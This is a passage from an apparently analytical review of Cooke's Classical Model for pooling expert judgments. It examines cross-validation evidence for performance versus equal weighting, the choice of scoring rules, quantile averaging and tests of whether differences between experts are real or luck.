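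Cooke reports two errors in the code that Flandoli and colleagues used. It chose the cut-off incorrectly and confused the ordinary and logarithmic versions of the flat background distribution. Two of their panels were small enough to rerun over every split, using code that Eggstaff and colleagues had written and checked against EXCALIBUR. In one, performance weighting's combined score fell from 0.093 to 0.072 but stayed above the 0.046 for equal weighting. In the other, on the volcano Vesuvius, performance weighting led by 0.377 to 0.365 in the original analysis, but equal weighting led by 0.380 to 0.231 in the rerun. The errors had favored performance weighting, which is Cooke's own method.

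Clemen's count looks more reliable than these, because Cooke, who had a strong motive to find mistakes in it, checked half of the panels and found none.

### Too few panels to settle it

Clemen's 9 wins in 14 and Cooke's 20 in 26 are compatible, though they sound like opposing results. If performance weighting won 77% of the time, as in Cooke's test, it would still win nine or fewer of 14 panels about one time in five. Clemen would have needed 11 wins for a significant result at the 5% level.

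Split-half tests may also be biased, as Cooke described in 2013. For a given score on the full set of seeds, an unusually good result on one half tends to go with a poor result on the other. Performance-weighted scores vary more than equal-weighted ones, so performance weighting might tend to win on one half and lose on the other, which would push its win rate towards 50% however good it really is. Cooke's data show little sign of this, since performance weighting won on one half and lost on the other in only two of the 13 panels.

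Low statistical power is a more serious problem. Cooke compared a pool whose 90% ranges contain the truth 90% of the time with a mildly overconfident pool whose ranges contain it 80% of the time. He estimates that telling the two apart by average statistical accuracy would take about 75 panels with five test questions each, or about 90 panels with ten questions each. The number rises because p-values behave oddly in samples this small. Five to eight panels would be enough to detect severe overconfidence, where the ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time. But Cooke says the difference in statistical accuracy between performance-weighted and equal-weighted pools is typically closer to the mild case, and none of these early tests had more than 40 panels.

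## What do tests over all splits of the seed questions show?

In the early tests, each team held out seed questions in its own way. In 2014, Justin Eggstaff, Thomas Mazzuchi and Shahram Sarkani instead used every possible split of each panel's seed questions. After some corrections, their code is the only cross-validation code that Cooke and colleagues know to agree with EXCALIBUR. Colson and Cooke ran it on 33 newer panels, and Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49. In all three tests, performance weighting beat equal weighting in a clear majority of panels because it gave narrower ranges, but in the two later tests its statistical accuracy on unseen questions was somewhat worse.

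### Every possible split

Ten seed questions can be split into a training set and a test set in 1,022 ways. Each question can go into either set, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 arrangements, but two of these leave one set empty. Ten of the splits have one training question, 252 have five and 45 have eight. For each split, the analyst calculates weights from the training set, uses them to pool the experts' answers to the test questions, and compares the pool's score with that of the equal-weighted pool. A plain average over all 1,022 splits would mostly reflect the middle training-set sizes, which have the most splits, so Eggstaff and colleagues first averaged the scores within each size.

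Each extra seed question doubles the computing time. Colson and Cooke needed more than 24 hours on a fast PC to run the 131,070 splits of a 17-seed panel. Eggstaff and colleagues divided any panel with more than 22 seeds into smaller panels.

Testing on every split still leaves a trade-off between the training set and the test set. With one training question, the formula for statistical accuracy gives an expert 0.66 if the truth falls inside the 90% range and 0.11 if it falls outside. A superb expert and a lucky one therefore tie, and the information score decides which of them gets more weight. Cooke, Wittmann and colleagues (2014), in *Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment*, warn that information often goes with poor accuracy, so this is a bad way to choose. With nine training questions, the weights are close to those the client would get, but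 a single test question can hardly distinguish a good pool from an overconfident one. Splits in the middle have both problems in a milder form. Averaging over many splits helps, but they all reuse the same ten questions, and Cooke, Wittmann and colleagues found it hard to judge how much the averaging helps. They concluded that nobody yet knew the best way to run such a test.

For two panels, Cooke set the weights from only one or two seeds and scored the resulting pools on all of the panel's seeds. In the panel on Asian carp in Lake Erie, which had many accurate experts, performance weighting beat equal weighting with all 15 one-seed training sets and 101 of the 105 two-seed sets. In the panel on the surgical repair of obstetric fistula, whose eight experts all scored poorly, it did so with only 21 of 55 sets. An expert who is bad overall can easily do well on one or two questions, be given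 most of the weight, and then do badly on the rest.

### Why train on 80%?

In his 2013 chapter, Cooke recommended putting fewer than half of the seeds in the training set and keeping at least eight, preferably nine, for testing. A panel with ten seeds would then train on one or two of them. Four years later, he and Colson recommended nearly the reverse, with 80% of the seeds used for training. They gave four reasons:

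- The experts' weights vary a lot from split to split when training sets are small, but settle down once the training set contains about 70% of the seeds.
- Weights based on 80% of the seeds resemble the ones the client will receive, which use all of them.
- The possible accuracy scores on two test questions still cover a wide range, from about 0.007 to 0.94 by the standard formula.
- The calculation is fast. A 22-seed panel has 7,315 splits at 80% and 170,544 at 70%.

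A panel's out-of-sample validity index is the performance-weighted pool's average combined score over these splits, divided by the equal-weighted pool's average. An index above 1 means the performance-weighted pool scored higher on average. Test sets this small inflate both pools' accuracy scores, but Colson and Cooke expect the ratio to cancel most of that effect.

Colson and Cooke chose a training size of 80% after seeing the results for every size, so we should check how much that choice matters. The table below gives their results for 33 panels. The average ratio is a geometric mean over panels, and the last column gives the probability of at least the observed number of wins if each method were equally likely to win a panel.

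| Share of seeds in training | Panels won by performance weighting | Average ratio | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 1.22 | 0.04 |
| 20% | 19 | 1.25 | 0.24 |
| 30% | 20 | 1.25 | 0.15 |
| 40% | 20 | 1.26 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 22 | 1.28 | 0.04 |
| 60% | 24 | 1.31 | 0.007 |
| 70% | 26 | 1.38 | 0.0007 |
| 80% | 26 | 1.44 | 0.0007 |
| 90% | 25 | 1.53 | 0.002 |

Performance weighting is ahead on average at every training size, so the choice of 80% did not create its advantage, though it does make the advantage look bigger and more certain. An older index, which combines all the training sizes, gives 23 wins, an average ratio of 1.32 and a probability of 0.018.

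The steady rise down the table makes sense if more training questions produce better weights. In the older panels, however, Eggstaff and colleagues found that performance weighting's lead in panels won shrank as the training set grew larger than the test set. Colson and Cooke point out that few panels have enough seed questions for very large training sets, which makes the older results for those sets unstable. This instability may fully explain why the two datasets show different trends.

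The index also depends on how the analyst averages the splits within a panel. Cooke prefers ordinary averages, because a geometric mean depends heavily on the lowest scores and would penalise performance weighting for being more variable. But a client receives one pool, not an average over many splits, and might well want that penalty. In the carp panel, with six training questions, performance weighting clearly outperforms equal weighting under both methods, with a ratio of 2.6 for ordinary averages and 2.2 for geometric ones.

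### The three tests

Eggstaff and colleagues tested 62 panels, and performance weighting had the higher combined score in 45. The size of the average advantage is less clear, because Cooke's 2013 chapter gives an average ratio of 2.46 for these data, while Colson and Cooke give 2.25. Checks against EXCALIBUR after publication found some coding errors, which Colson and Cooke describe as minor and affecting only a few cases. They corrected the code for their own test but did not recalculate the 2014 results.

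Eggstaff and colleagues also compared the pools' medians. The performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equal-weighted one in 74% of about 75 million predictions. If every held-back question in every split counts as one prediction, a ten-seed panel produces about 5,000 predictions and a 22-seed panel, the largest size in the data, about 46 million. One or two large panels therefore probably account for most of the total, so the 74% is weak evidence of how often performance weighting gives the better median in a typical panel.

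Some of the 62 "panels" were also parts of the same large panel, with the same experts. Colson and Cooke removed these and the panels that were also in their own set, which left 40. Performance weighting did better than equal weighting in 31 of the 40. On the same all-sizes index, it also did better in 23 of the 33 panels in their own set. The combined result is 54 of 73 panels, which would happen about once in 40,000 times if the two methods were equally good.

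The 33 newer panels are the better evidence because they were more uniform in design and their results came from the corrected code. With 80% of the seed questions used for training, performance weighting won on 26 of the 33 panels, and the average ratio was 1.44. The median was 1.40, so the average isn't due to a few extreme panels. (The published table gives one haemophilia panel a ratio of 10476, but the rest of its row implies about 1.48.) A rough 95% interval for the average, treating the panels as independent, is 1.2 to 1.7. Performance weighting has a real advantage on this measure, but the ratio is much smaller than the in-sample ratio of 3.36.

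The older panels show a larger advantage than the newer ones, 2.25 against 1.32 when both use all training sizes, and the reason isn't obvious. Colson and Cooke note that more of the older panels had many seed questions, but within their own 33 panels the number of seed questions has no relation to the index.

Cooke and colleagues then added 16 panels, for a total of 49. Performance weighting won 42 of the 49, with an average ratio of 1.63. It had won 26 of the first 33, so unless some of those earlier results changed, it won all 16 of the new ones. The averages for the 33 and the 49 panels imply a ratio of about 2.1 for the new panels alone. Colson and Cooke had fixed the 80% rule before anyone ran it on the new panels, so nobody could have chosen it to suit those panels.

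Sixteen wins out of 16 is still slightly weaker evidence than it looks. Four of the new panels are closely related, because they all assessed future antimicrobial resistance, in France, Italy, Spain and the UK. In the Spanish panel, both pools had a statistical accuracy below 0.0001 on the in-sample scores Cooke published in 2022, so a win there is of no use to a client.

### Narrower ranges, lower accuracy

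Performance weighting did worse than equal weighting out-of-sample on one of the two parts of the combined score, statistical accuracy, although it is usually the more accurate in-sample. Its average out-of-sample accuracy over the 49 panels was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weighting. Colson and Cooke had also found lower out-of-sample accuracy for performance weighting in the 33 panels, where it was about 75% of equal weighting's when 80% of the seed questions were used for training.

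Performance weighting offsets its lower accuracy with a higher information score, which was about twice that of equal weighting when the training set held at least half of the seeds. Three-quarters of the accuracy times twice the information gives 1.5, close to the reported ratio of 1.44. A client who chooses performance weighting can expect 90% ranges about half as wide, with somewhat lower accuracy.

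Cooke and colleagues consider the narrower ranges worth the loss of accuracy, which they call modest. The loss is modest by the standards of the Classical Model, since experts on a single panel often differ in accuracy by several orders of magnitude. But overconfidence can't lower the score much when a test set has only two or three questions, so an average of 0.43 doesn't show that the narrower ranges are trustworthy.

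Performance weighting can find the better experts and still produce a less accurate pool than equal weighting. Averaging many overconfident distributions gives a wide distribution, which can be well calibrated even when few of its members are. In 2013, Cooke argued that experts who are more accurate than average in-sample should do at least as well as randomly chosen experts on new questions. That is plausible, but equal weighting pools the whole panel rather than choosing an expert at random.

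The in-sample scores that Colson and Cooke list for each panel show how much depends on information. In 28 of the 33 panels, the performance-weighted pool was at least 30% more informative than the equal-weighted pool on the seed questions, and it scored higher out-of-sample in 25 of those. In the other five, it was either less informative or at most about 8% more informative. It scored lower out-of-sample in four of them, and in the fifth, the Great Lakes panel, the ratio was 1.02.

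In three of those five panels, the performance-weighted pool was less informative than the equal-weighted one and won in-sample only because it was more accurate. One is the Great Lakes panel. In the other two, the performance-weighted pool's accuracy was 0.68 against 0.12 (on air traffic controllers' errors) and 0.88 against 0.33 (on surgical procedures, a panel that Colson and Cooke call San Diego). Out-of-sample, the large leads in accuracy disappeared, and the ratios of combined scores were 1.02, 1.00 and 0.44. Three panels aren't many, but their results fit the overall averages well.

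### Panels where the test went well or badly

Colson and Cooke examined two panels in detail. Biol_Agent, with 12 experts and 12 seed questions, concerned how people respond to different doses of bioterror agents. Performance weighting outperformed equal weighting at every training size, by a ratio that grew from 1.3 with the smallest training sets to 2.4 with the largest. San Diego, with eight experts and ten seed questions, was the worst panel in the set for performance weighting. It did worse than equal weighting at every training size, with ratios between 0.27 and 0.58, though it had done better in-sample. The table adds three other panels from the same data.

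| Panel | Best expert's statistical accuracy | In-sample combined score, performance weighting | In-sample combined score, equal weighting | Out-of-sample ratio at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biol_Agent | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 2.01 |
| San Diego | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Great Lakes | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 1.02 |
| Flight crew errors | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 7.49 |
| Nebraska | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 1.73 |

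In San Diego, the best expert had a combined score of only 0.04, while the performance-weighted pool had 0.61. A pool can be that much better than all of its members if their errors cancel on the ten seed questions. When the analyst removes some of those questions, the weights change and the errors no longer cancel. In Biol_Agent, the best expert had a combined score of 0.31, so that expert could account for much of the pool's 0.41. Colson and Cooke point to San Diego's weak best expert and the unusually low information of its pool, but they do not claim to have found the cause of the difference.

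Nebraska is the strangest of the five because performance weighting did worse than equal weighting in-sample but does better out-of-sample when 80% of the seed questions are used for training. The only expert given any weight was inaccurate but gave much narrower ranges than the equal-weighted pool. Equal weighting does better at every training size up to 60%, where the test sets have at least four questions, but worse when they have three or fewer. This suggests that very short tests can fail to penalize a narrow but inaccurate pool for its errors.

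The 16 later panels seem to include two more cases like this. In Cooke's 2022 list, equal weighting scores higher than performance weighting in-sample in a panel on political violence (0.46 to 0.23) and in one on oil emissions and prices (0.18 to 0.08). If performance weighting won all 16 out-of-sample, it won these two. The comparison isn't exact, because the in-sample figures use item weights and the out-of-sample test uses global weights. Still, if a method does worse on the questions used to fit it than on new ones, that is a reason to be suspicious of the test.

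Colson and Cooke suggest that analysts could calculate the index for each new panel and consider equal weights if performance weighting does better only in-sample. Under that rule, analysts would have considered equal weights for the San Diego panel. In Nebraska, an analyst who relied on the index alone would have given all the weight to an expert who fails a standard test. The index seems much safer for summarizing many panels than for choosing weights in a single panel.

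### What goes with success?

Colson and Cooke used rank correlations to look for features of the 33 panels that went with a high index. A rank correlation compares the panels' order on two measures and runs from −1 to 1.

| Feature of the panel | Rank correlation with the index | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Number of experts | −0.19 | 0.28 |
| Number of seed questions | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| Three quantiles instead of five | 0.02 | 0.91 |
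| Group sessions instead of individual interviews | −0.17 | 0.35 |
| Statistical accuracy of the equal-weighted pool | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Statistical accuracy of the performance-weighted pool | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Statistical accuracy of the best expert | 0.50 | below 0.01 |
| Statistical accuracy of the second-best expert | 0.32 | 0.07 |

Only the best expert's accuracy has a clear relationship with the index. The average ratio was 1.54 in panels where that expert's accuracy was above 0.05, the usual threshold for rejection, and 1.14 in the others. Cooke and colleagues found the same pattern in the 49 panels, where the average was 2.1 when the best expert's accuracy was above 0.5 and 1.2 when it was below. The average was also higher in panels where the best expert had all the weight (2.0) than in the others (1.4).

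These results support the usual explanation that performance weighting helps when a panel contains someone good enough to deserve more weight, and adds little when everyone is poor. At least on this measure, they also count against the intuition that giving all the weight to one person must be the riskiest outcome.

However, the correlation is partly built in, because Colson and Cooke measured the best expert's accuracy on all the seed questions, including those used for testing. If an expert did well on all ten, a pool that relies on that expert will tend to do well on any two of them. A cleaner check would measure the best expert's accuracy on the training questions alone and see whether it predicts the result on the test questions. A pool of one expert also usually gains on information, however good the expert is.

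The absence of a correlation with the number of seed questions is weak evidence that a few are enough. The panels had between 7 and 17 seeds, and just over half had exactly ten, so the number varied little and any effect would be hard to detect. With 33 panels, moderate effects of panel size or interview format could also easily go undetected.

### How far to trust the counts

Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 42 of 49 panels. Cooke and colleagues put the probability of at least that many wins at about two in ten million if the methods were equally good. They used a sign test, which ignores the size of each win, so the Great Lakes panel, at 1.02, counts as much as the flight crew panel, at 7.49. The test also assumes that the panels are independent. Cooke and colleagues say that no expert sat on more than one of the 49 panels, and Colson and Cooke left out the Montserrat and World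 Health Organization studies because their panels overlapped heavily. But panels can be alike without sharing experts. For example, six of the 33 dealt with grants to enrol children in health insurance, all for the same foundation. Counting related panels as one would weaken the result, though many would have to be merged to overturn it.

A more serious limitation is that the test rejects only the hypothesis that each method is equally likely to get the higher combined score. That hypothesis can be false even if the weights contain no information about who the better experts are, because small pools usually get higher information scores whoever is in them. A fairer test would compare performance weighting with pools of one or two experts chosen at random.

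The tests also cover only global weights, because item weights are harder to program. Colson and Cooke say that item weights are more common in practice and call for a cross-validation of them. Clients who receive an item-weighted pool are therefore relying on evidence about a slightly different method. The earlier results suggest that the code optimised the cut-off, although Cooke's 2022 document lists the "inability to include optimization" among the difficulties of cross-validation. In one panel on ice sheets, only 8 of the 20 experts received any weight in any of the 560 splits, whereas non-optimised weights would have given every expert some.

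Most of the data come from people who use and promote the method. Of the 33 panels Cooke lists, Willy Aspinall ran 11, and the Center for Disease Dynamics, Economics & Policy, where Colson worked, ran another 11. Teams at Delft and at universities working with Cooke ran several of the rest. This isn't improper, since the people who know a method best tend to run the studies, and Cooke has made the data public. But these analysts are probably better than most at writing seed questions, so a less experienced team might not get the same results.

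The three tests aren't independent. Mazzuchi was an author of the first and third, Cooke of the second and third, and all three used versions of the same code. More recent work has added little to the comparison. Cooke's 2022 update extended the in-sample results to 58 panels but cited the 49-panel test for out-of-sample results. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (2025), by Rongen, Nane and colleagues, including Cooke, applied five measures of accuracy to 6,864 expert estimates from 49 Classical Model panels, but it examined how the measures behave rather than whether performance weights beat equal ones. A rerun of the 49 panels by outsiders with their own code would be more valuable now than another ten panels from the same analysts.

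## Does the winner depend on how the pool is scored?

Outsiders who reran the 49 panels would also have to choose how to score the pools. The tests over all splits relied mainly on the combined score, which analysts also use to set the weights and the cut-off. Critics call this circular because analysts tune only the performance-weighted pool to the score used to compare the two pools.

Defenders reply that the test questions are new. That rules out a win based on luck, but it doesn't show whether a pool tuned to the combined score would also win on a measure that matters more to the client. Cooke points out that tuning to a score does not guarantee a win on it. In one comparison, weighting experts by likelihood (how probable their distributions made the true values) did not give the pool a better likelihood score than performance or equal weighting. His point is fair, but it doesn't show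 which pool wins on other measures, such as the distance between the pool's median and the truth, which Clemen had already proposed.

### Two questions, five possible scores

The most common number of seed questions is ten, of which the 80% rule leaves two for testing. With two test questions, statistical accuracy can take only five values. In the table, the central bins are the two inside the 90% range, one on each side of the median.

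| Where the two true values fall | Statistical accuracy | Chance of this for a perfectly calibrated pool |
|---|---|---|
| One in each central bin | 0.94 | 40.5% |
| Both in the same central bin | 0.36 | 40.5% |
| One in a central bin, one outside the range | 0.19 | 18% |
| One outside at each end | 0.03 | 0.5% |
| Both outside at the same end | 0.007 | 0.5% |

The score depends most on whether the two true values fall on opposite sides of the median, which has a 50% chance of happening if the pool is calibrated. If they fall on the same side, the score drops from 0.94 to 0.36. If just one true value falls outside the range, the score drops further, to 0.19.

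A perfectly calibrated pool averages 0.56 on this test. A pool averages 0.65 if its ranges are so wide that both values always land in the central bins, with each value equally likely to fall above or below the median. Excessive width therefore raises the accuracy score slightly, which could explain some of equal weighting's lead in accuracy.

The combined score has a larger bias in the other direction. Suppose an analyst halves the ranges of a perfectly calibrated pool around the same medians, without learning anything new. If the errors follow a normal curve, the 90% ranges now contain the truth about 59% of the time, and the information score roughly doubles. The table shows the effect on the combined score. It uses averages from Cooke's simulations for five and ten questions, in which the overconfident pool's ranges contain the truth 60% of the time.

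| Test questions | Average accuracy, calibrated pool | Average accuracy, halved ranges | Change in combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.33 | +16% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.23 | −8% |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.13 | −41% |

An analyst can raise a pool's score on a two-question test by making the pool worse, because a short test barely penalizes a narrow pool for its misses. This tends to favor the performance-weighted pool, which is usually narrower than the equal-weighted one. Colson and Cooke expect a short test to affect both pools about equally, which would be right if the pools were similar in width.

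The equal-weighted pool shows how lenient the short tests are, because its weights don't depend on any seed questions. In *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022), its statistical accuracy averages 0.31 over the full seed sets of the 49 panels and 0.54 over the short test sets, although the pool is essentially the same. The performance-weighted pool's average falls from 0.54 on the full sets that determined its weights to 0.43 on the short test sets. Shorter tests should have raised its score too, so it probably loses more accuracy on new questions than this drop suggests.

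Performance weighting's advantage grows with the size of the training set. Better weights could explain part of this, and so could the smaller test set that remains, because it penalizes overconfidence less. The weaker penalty can't explain the whole advantage, though, because performance weighting was still ahead in tests on half of the seed questions. With five test questions, halving a calibrated pool's ranges without otherwise improving them would have lowered its score.

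### Other yardsticks

The quantile score, or pinball loss, measures how far a stated quantile is from the truth and charges more for errors on one side. For a quantile q at level τ and a true value x, the loss is

τ × (x − q) if x is above q, and (1 − τ) × (q − x) if x is below it.

For a 95% quantile, the loss is 0.95 for each unit by which the truth exceeds the stated value and 0.05 for each unit by which it falls below. Experts minimise their expected loss by stating the value they think has a 95% chance of being at least as high as the truth.

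In the invented panel on foodborne infections, the equal-weighted pool had quantiles of 11, 41 and 105 thousand, and the weighted pool had 12, 36 and 79 thousand. If 80,000 people fall ill, the three losses add up to 24.2 for the equal-weighted pool and 26.4 for the weighted one. If 100,000 fall ill, they add up to 34.2 and 56.4. Each pool's statistical accuracy is the same for both outcomes, because both lie above the weighted pool's 95% quantile and inside the equal-weighted pool's range, but the difference would matter a lot to a ministry deciding how many hospital beds to provide.

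The continuous ranked probability score extends this to the whole distribution. It is twice the average quantile loss over all levels from 0 to 1, and it equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number. The Brier score applies to yes-or-no events, such as whether infections exceed 80,000. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the true value.

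| Yardstick | Do honest answers give the best expected score? | Does it depend on units? |
|---|---|---|
| Combined score | Only as the number of questions grows without limit | No |
| Quantile score | Yes, for the stated quantiles | Yes |
| Continuous ranked probability score | Yes, for the whole distribution | Yes |
| Brier score | Yes, for fixed yes-or-no events | No |
| Logarithmic score | Yes, for the whole distribution | Not when comparing two pools |
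| Distance of the median from the truth | Yes, but only for the median | Yes |
| Percentage error | No | No |

All the scores in the table that are proper for ranges or whole distributions would penalize the analyst who halved the ranges. With normally distributed errors, halving the ranges raises the expected quantile loss at the usual three levels by 18% and worsens the expected continuous ranked probability score by 8%. These expected changes don't depend on the number of questions, though a short test measures them less precisely.

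Colson and Cooke's objection to adding errors in different units does apply to scores that depend on units. But the analyst can divide each question's loss by a scale chosen in advance, or score the logarithms of the quantities, and honest quantiles will still give the best expected score. The choice of scale affects how much each question counts, so the analyst should try more than one. The logarithmic score avoids the problem, since a change of units adds the same constant to both pools' scores. However, it depends heavily on how the analyst filled in the distribution between and beyond the three quantiles.

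Cooke's deeper objection is that a total over separate questions can hide bad calibration. In his example, an expert who gives each of 100 coin tosses a 50% chance of heads gets the same total however many land heads. Suppose a second expert always says 90%. If all 100 tosses land heads, the average Brier loss is 0.25 for the first expert and 0.01 for the second. If 50 do, the losses are 0.25 and 0.41. In both cases, the better expert has the lower loss. Tests of performance weighting also compare scores, so the objection is much weaker here.

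Cooke's rain forecaster example holds up better under this kind of check, because the badly calibrated forecaster does win the comparison. However, Cooke also describes a way to split an additive score into one part for calibration and another for how well the forecaster separates wet days from dry ones. With the Brier loss, the timid forecaster's 0.0825 is entirely calibration error, while the accurate forecaster's 0.1675 includes none. Reporting both parts would make this difference visible, though ten seed questions are too few to estimate them well.

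Cooke is right to warn against applying the quadratic score to the four bins of the Classical Model. That score is proper when the events are fixed and the expert chooses their probabilities, but in the Classical Model the probabilities are fixed and the expert chooses where the bins begin and end. An expert would score 0.49 whenever the truth lands inside the 90% range and −0.31 whenever it lands outside, so the best strategy would be to give enormous ranges.

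Equal weighting would not necessarily win under a proper score. A performance-weighted pool may have better medians as well as narrower ranges, and the quantile score would reward both. The tests over all splits didn't use the quantile score. A 2026 simulation did, but its experts were artificial. The seed data are public, so anyone with working cross-validation code could add quantile scores with fairly little work.

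### When the client wants one number

Cooke and colleagues compared point forecasts on the seed questions of the 49 panels, using the plain average of the experts' medians as the benchmark. For each question, they divided the benchmark's error by the error of a pool's median. They took the geometric mean of these ratios over 570 questions, leaving out ten where the performance-weighted median was exactly right, which would have made the ratio infinite.

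The mean ratio of the benchmark's error to the pool's error was 1.65 for performance weighting and 1.46 for equal weighting. A ratio of 1.65 means the pool's error is 1/1.65 of the benchmark's, or 39% lower, and a ratio of 1.46 means it is 32% lower. Cooke and colleagues incorrectly describe these reductions as 65% and 46%.

Dividing one ratio by the other gives 1.13, so performance weighting's errors were about 12% smaller than equal weighting's. Most of the improvement over the benchmark came from pooling the distributions before taking the median, which equal weighting does too. The comparison is also in-sample, since Cooke and colleagues describe no split into training and test questions for it. This doesn't affect the equal-weighted pool, which has no weights to fit, but it may have inflated performance weighting's 12% advantage.

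Evidence from outside this comparison is mixed. In the older panels, the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth in 74% of out-of-sample predictions, though one or two large panels probably dominate that figure. A 1996 Delft study, mentioned in Cooke's 2008 reply to Clemen, found no significant difference in how close the two pools' medians were to the truth.

Cooke and colleagues also measured each error as a multiple of the true value, so an error of 3.8 means the forecast was off by 380%.

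| Point forecast | Ordinary average error | Geometric mean error |
|---|---|---|
| Median of pool with item weights | 2.2 | 0.38 |
| Median of pool with global weights | 2.7 | 0.40 |
| Median of pool with non-optimised weights | 2.3 | 0.37 |
| Median of equal-weighted pool | 3.8 | 0.43 |
| Performance-weighted average of medians | 279 | 0.42 |
| Equal-weighted average of medians | 1,472 | 0.63 |

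By the geometric mean, the best forecasts came from non-optimised weighting, which gives every expert some weight. Concentrating the weight on one or two experts seems to have no benefit when the client only wants a single number. The gap between the ordinary averages of 3.8 and 2.2 could easily be noise. The equal-weighted pool's errors have a standard deviation of 45, so its average of 3.8 has a standard error of about 1.9 by the usual formula.

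Fat tails make even that standard error too small. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, examined 40 panels with at least ten experts and ten seed questions each, and found that the running average of the individual experts' errors never converged. The average of the experts' medians had a mean error of 23,221 times the true value. Choosing the most statistically accurate expert in each panel would have reduced this to 6.3, although Cooke identified that expert using the same questions.

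Cooke takes the rise in average error from 1,472 in the 49 panels to 23,221 in these larger ones as a sign that big panels do worse. His own point about fat tails makes this hard to accept. On one question with a tiny true value, the averaged forecast was off by about eight orders of magnitude, which is enough to account for the whole average. There is a weak tendency for larger panels to have larger percentage errors, but their experts also have somewhat higher statistical accuracy on average, so whether panel size seems to hurt or help depends on the measure.

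Percentage error is also flawed because it favours low forecasts. Suppose the truth is equally likely to be 1, 10 or 100. Forecasting the median, 10, gives an expected error of 3.3 times the true value. Forecasting 1 gives only 0.63, because an underestimate of a positive quantity can't be off by more than 100%. An average of medians scores badly on this measure whenever one expert gives an enormous number. The median of the experts' medians, the kind of estimate Galton chose for his ox, would be little affected by such an expert, and it doesn't require pooling distributions. Cooke and colleagues didn't include it, which made their benchmark easier to beat.

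### Averaging quantiles

Averaging the experts' 5% and 95% quantiles causes a different problem. The width of the resulting range is always the average of the experts' widths, however far apart their ranges are. In the example with ranges of 0 to 1 and 10 to 11, the result was one unit wide. If the second expert had said 1,000 to 1,001, the result would be 500 to 501, still one unit wide.

The variance of a linear pool is the average of the experts' variances plus the variance of their means. If the experts in the original example have normal distributions, the average variance is about 0.09 and the variance of the means is 25. Almost all of the pool's uncertainty comes from disagreement between the experts, which quantile averaging discards. Cooke proves that the average of the experts' variances is an upper bound on the variance of a quantile average and a lower bound on the variance of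 a linear pool.

Some forecasters prefer quantile averaging because a linear pool is too wide when experts are individually well calibrated but disagree, and averaging quantiles can correct that. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub adopted the method. It also suits interpolation. If an expert has given distributions for the spread of a pollutant 10 and 20 km downwind, averaging their quantiles gives a sensible distribution for 15 km, whereas a linear pool can be wider than the distribution for 20 km.

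Most of the experts in Cooke's panels were overconfident, and averaging their quantiles preserved the overconfidence. The table gives his results for the 49 panels, scored on all their seed questions.

| Method | Panels rejected at the 5% level | Panels rejected at the 0.1% level | Average information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile averaging | 28 | 15 | 1.03 |
| Performance weighting | 3 | 1 | 1.01 |
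| Equal weighting | 2 | 1 | 0.49 |

In the panel on oil emissions and prices, the equal-weighted pool had a statistical accuracy of 0.88, compared with about two in ten billion for the quantile average. The performance-weighted results are in-sample, but the other two methods don't use the seed questions to set weights, so they can be compared fairly with each other. Even within this one dataset, the winner depends on the measure. Equal weighting has the fewest rejections, while performance weighting has the highest combined score in 40 of the 49 panels.

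Quantile averaging could also serve as a control in the cross-validation tests, scored on the same two- and three-question test sets. Its ranges are about as narrow as those of performance weighting, but it doesn't give better experts more weight. If it also beat equal weighting on those sets, much of performance weighting's advantage there might come from narrow ranges alone.

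## Are the differences between experts lasting or luck?

Comparing pools is an indirect way to find out whether some experts are better than others, because a pool can score better just by being narrow. Marti, Mazzuchi and Cooke (2021), in *Are Performance Weights Beneficial?*, tested the experts directly by asking whether their scores within a panel differ by more than chance would produce. The random expert hypothesis is the claim that they do not. If this hypothesis is true, the top scorer on a panel did best because the questions happened to suit them or because they were less distracted than the others, and they would probably lose the lead on another ten questions.

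### Shuffling the answers

Under the random expert hypothesis, it makes no difference which member of the panel gave which answer. The test therefore mixes the answers up and checks whether anything changes:

1. For the first seed question, the analyst deals out the panel's answers at random to an equal number of invented experts. Each answer is a full set of quantiles.
2. The analyst does the same for every other seed question, with a fresh deal each time. One invented expert might end up with Expert 2's answer to the first question, Expert 1's to the second and Expert 3's to the third.
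3. The analyst scores the invented experts in the usual way and records the average, highest and lowest statistical accuracy on the panel, and the standard deviation.
4. After 1,000 shuffles, the analyst looks at where the real panel's figures fall among the shuffled ones.

Shuffling changes which experts have the misses but not the panel's total. It can still change the panel's average statistical accuracy, because an expert's score falls steeply as their misses increase. The two experts in the worked example, whose true values fell 1, 4, 4, 1 and 3, 2, 2, 3 across the bins, scored 0.83 and 0.002, an average of 0.42. If a shuffle shared the misses out evenly, both would have the pattern 2, 3, 3, 2 and a score of 0.10. A panel that mixes good and bad experts should therefore have a higher average than most of its shuffled versions.

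Experts on the same panel tend to make the same mistakes. Wilson (2017), in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, examined all the panels in the Delft database and found that correlations between experts were more common than correlations within one expert's judgments. These shared mistakes can't produce a false result, because shuffling only moves answers between experts within a question, so the shuffled panels contain the same mistakes.

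### Real panels against shuffled ones

Cooke and colleagues ran the test on 49 panels. If the differences between experts were luck, the real average would exceed the 95th percentile of the shuffled averages in about 2.45 panels, but it did so in 20. They also ranked each real panel from 0 to 1 among its shuffled versions and added up the 49 ranks. Luck alone would give a sum close to 24.5, with a standard deviation of 2.02. The actual sum was 38.36, and the probability of getting one that high by luck is about 3.5 in a trillion.

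The table gives the results for all four figures. "More extreme" means lower for the lowest score and higher for the other three. (The counts follow from the published p-values.)

| Statistical accuracy on the panel | Panels more extreme than their shuffled median, out of 49 | p-value of the sum test |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 42 | 0.0000000000035 |
| Lowest | 40 | 0.00000000003 |
| Standard deviation | 40 | 0.0000000007 |
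| Highest | 37 | 0.000003 |

Real panels also stood out more when they had more seed questions (rank correlation 0.40 for the average). One would expect this if the differences between experts are real, because luck averages out over a longer test.

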